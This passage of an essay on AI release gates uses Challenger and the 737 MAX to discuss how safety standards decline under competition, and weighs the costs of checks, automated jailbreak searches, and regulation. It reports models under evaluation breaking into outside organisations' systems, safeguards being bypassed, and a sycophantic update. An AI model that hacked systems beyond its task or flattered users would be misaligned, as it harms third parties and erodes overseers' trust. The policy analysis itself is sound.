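Three disasters illustrate these causes. Before the Challenger launch in January 1986, engineers warned that the cold might make rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. They had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return had made the damage seem more acceptable. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators were used to handling minor faults with informal workarounds and misunderstood a more serious one. Boeing expanded the role of a flight-control program on its 737 MAX in steps,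 and judged each step acceptable, before two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

After Airbus announced a competing aircraft, Boeing modified the 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane. If regulators certified the result as a variant of the old model, airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for pilots. Boeing therefore had a commercial reason to present the change as small, much as OpenAI avoided having to produce a report by not classing GPT-4.1 as a frontier model.

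The strict release rule treats a good record as evidence that the next step is safe, as NASA did before Challenger, but it also requires a check on how much the record can prove. The shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew, which showed with 95% confidence only that the chance of a loss was below about 12% per flight. The launch was also forecast to be colder than any before it, so the record didn't cover those conditions. A statistical gate would have rejected the launch on either ground. The danger comes when a company stops making these checks because the results have always been reassuring.

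Barkett and colleagues argue that all four causes are present at AI developers, which write and enforce most of their own safety policies. Published research supports this, as do safety researchers who left and said publicly that their companies put products first. But the paper's three cases all ended in disaster, so they show how standards decline, not how often the decline leads to disaster. Other organisations may have worked under similar pressure for decades without one.

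A gate that controls only public release also can't prevent harm during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google and Meta reported similar break-ins during tests. A company that rushes its internal work could therefore cause damage even if it followed its release rule perfectly.

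### What a gate costs the leader

A release gate uses up a larger share of a developer's lead when that lead is short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated in early December that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best closed ones. A four-week gate would use about a third of that lead. By one measure, the closest commercial rival is much nearer, since GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated network attack about four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

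| Length of the gate | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a four-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3% | 11% |
| 2 weeks | 15% | 50% |
| 4 weeks | 31% | 100% |
| 8 weeks | 62% | 200% |

These figures assume the rival has no gate. If every developer waits four weeks, they release in the same order, but users wait longer.

If a check takes four weeks, a company that trains its next model during the check falls back by four weeks once and keeps the rest of its lead. The delays add up if the next model can't start until the current one has passed, for instance because it needs records of the current one in use. Suppose the company starts 13 weeks ahead of a rival, and both would otherwise release a similar improvement every eight weeks. Each check then delays the company by another four weeks. Its lead shrinks to nine weeks, then five, then one, and after the fourth release it is three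 weeks behind.

Weeks are only a rough measure of the loss. Customers who have built a model into their software may not switch to get a better one a month sooner, while others may move at once to whatever scores highest. A lead in general ability is also a poor guide to how well a specialised product will compete on price or reliability. Still, the estimate shows why the length of a gate matters so much, since a three-day check leaves most of a lead intact even when that lead is only four weeks.

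### Faster checks

Automation could make a gate short enough for companies to keep it despite competition, and there is some evidence that it can replace slow human work. Anthropic aimed to develop an automated method for finding jailbreaks that was as effective as all the outsiders in its bug bounties, which pay people for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, ahead of its January 2027 target, after comparing the automated system with bounties that ran between April and September.

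That result covers only attacks on the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and Anthropic judged its own success. The comparison measured what each method found, not how fast it worked. Still, a system that can repeat such a search for every release would remove one reason to wait months.

Other evidence takes time however fast the computers are. A replay of old conversations can finish quickly, but it can't show whether someone will come to depend on a flattering chatbot over several months. Amodei's proposals suggest that he thinks some checks need weeks. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that he suggested a law on the same subject start with 60 to 90 days. That wait would restrict a company's internal use of a model, not its release,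 but it could still use up most of a three-month lead if rivals did not have to wait too.

### The price of a failure

A developer might also keep its gate because a failure would hurt it more than the delay would, but the evidence for this is mixed. Cruise lost its permits after a crash and never recovered as a robotaxi business. But OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days and remained one of the leading developers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days in June 2026 after researchers got past its safeguards. That was shorter than a four-week gate, though this comparison counts only lost time.

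Investors do not seem to have punished the break-ins of 2026 severely either. Anthropic made the largest initial public offering on record less than four months after it disclosed three of them. Its shares might have sold for more without the break-ins, but the offering suggests that a company can't count on investors to penalize such failures heavily enough to protect the release gate.

A failure can also damage public trust in every developer, including careful ones. Suppose that in the simple game, both companies lose 1.5 whenever at least one skips its gate. If the rival keeps its gate, a company gets 3 by keeping its own and 2.5 by skipping, so it should keep its gate. If the rival skips, the company gets −0.5 by keeping and 0.5 by skipping, so it should skip too. Shared losses therefore make cooperation possible but not certain, because each company's best choice depends on what it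 expects the other to do. This is close to Anthropic's position that it will match careful rivals but can't promise to wait for careless ones.

### Rules that bind every developer

A law can remove that uncertainty by imposing the same gate on everyone. Amodei called in November for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk had supported his call in September for the industry to slow down. Companies that would not wait alone may therefore accept a delay that also applies to their rivals. They may have mixed motives, since a rule that slows everyone equally also helps the leader stay ahead.

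Laws have already affected what companies write down. OpenAI produced a framework specifically to meet rules in California and the EU, and that framework has no clause on rivals. But California's maximum fine is $1 million, about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its public offering. If releasing a model a month early is worth more than the fine, the fine alone won't change a company's decision. Changing it would take bad publicity, court orders, fear of stricter rules or much larger fines.

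Liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, could also make skipping a release gate more expensive. One advantage is that the amount owed would grow with the damage. But a company might give less weight to a lawsuit that comes years later, or lack the money to pay for a catastrophe. Fernández Domingos and Han list liability, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns among the measures to test in future experiments, so their race experiment gives no direct evidence about whether any of them would work.

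National laws also only partly reach foreign rivals. A country can require a check before any company sells a model there, as the FDA does for medical devices, but it can't stop a foreign developer from selling elsewhere or publishing a model for anyone to download. Amodei cites competition with authoritarian states as one reason to reject a complete pause. In the simple game, if a penalty applies to only one developer, that developer keeps its gate while the other skips its own and gets a payoff of 4.

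Even a rule that covers all competitors needs an inspector who is independent of them. Boeing needed approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to sell the 737 MAX, but Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on the agency's behalf, and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI evaluators be funded by sources other than the companies they assess, have access that doesn't depend on those companies' cooperation, and publish their findings.
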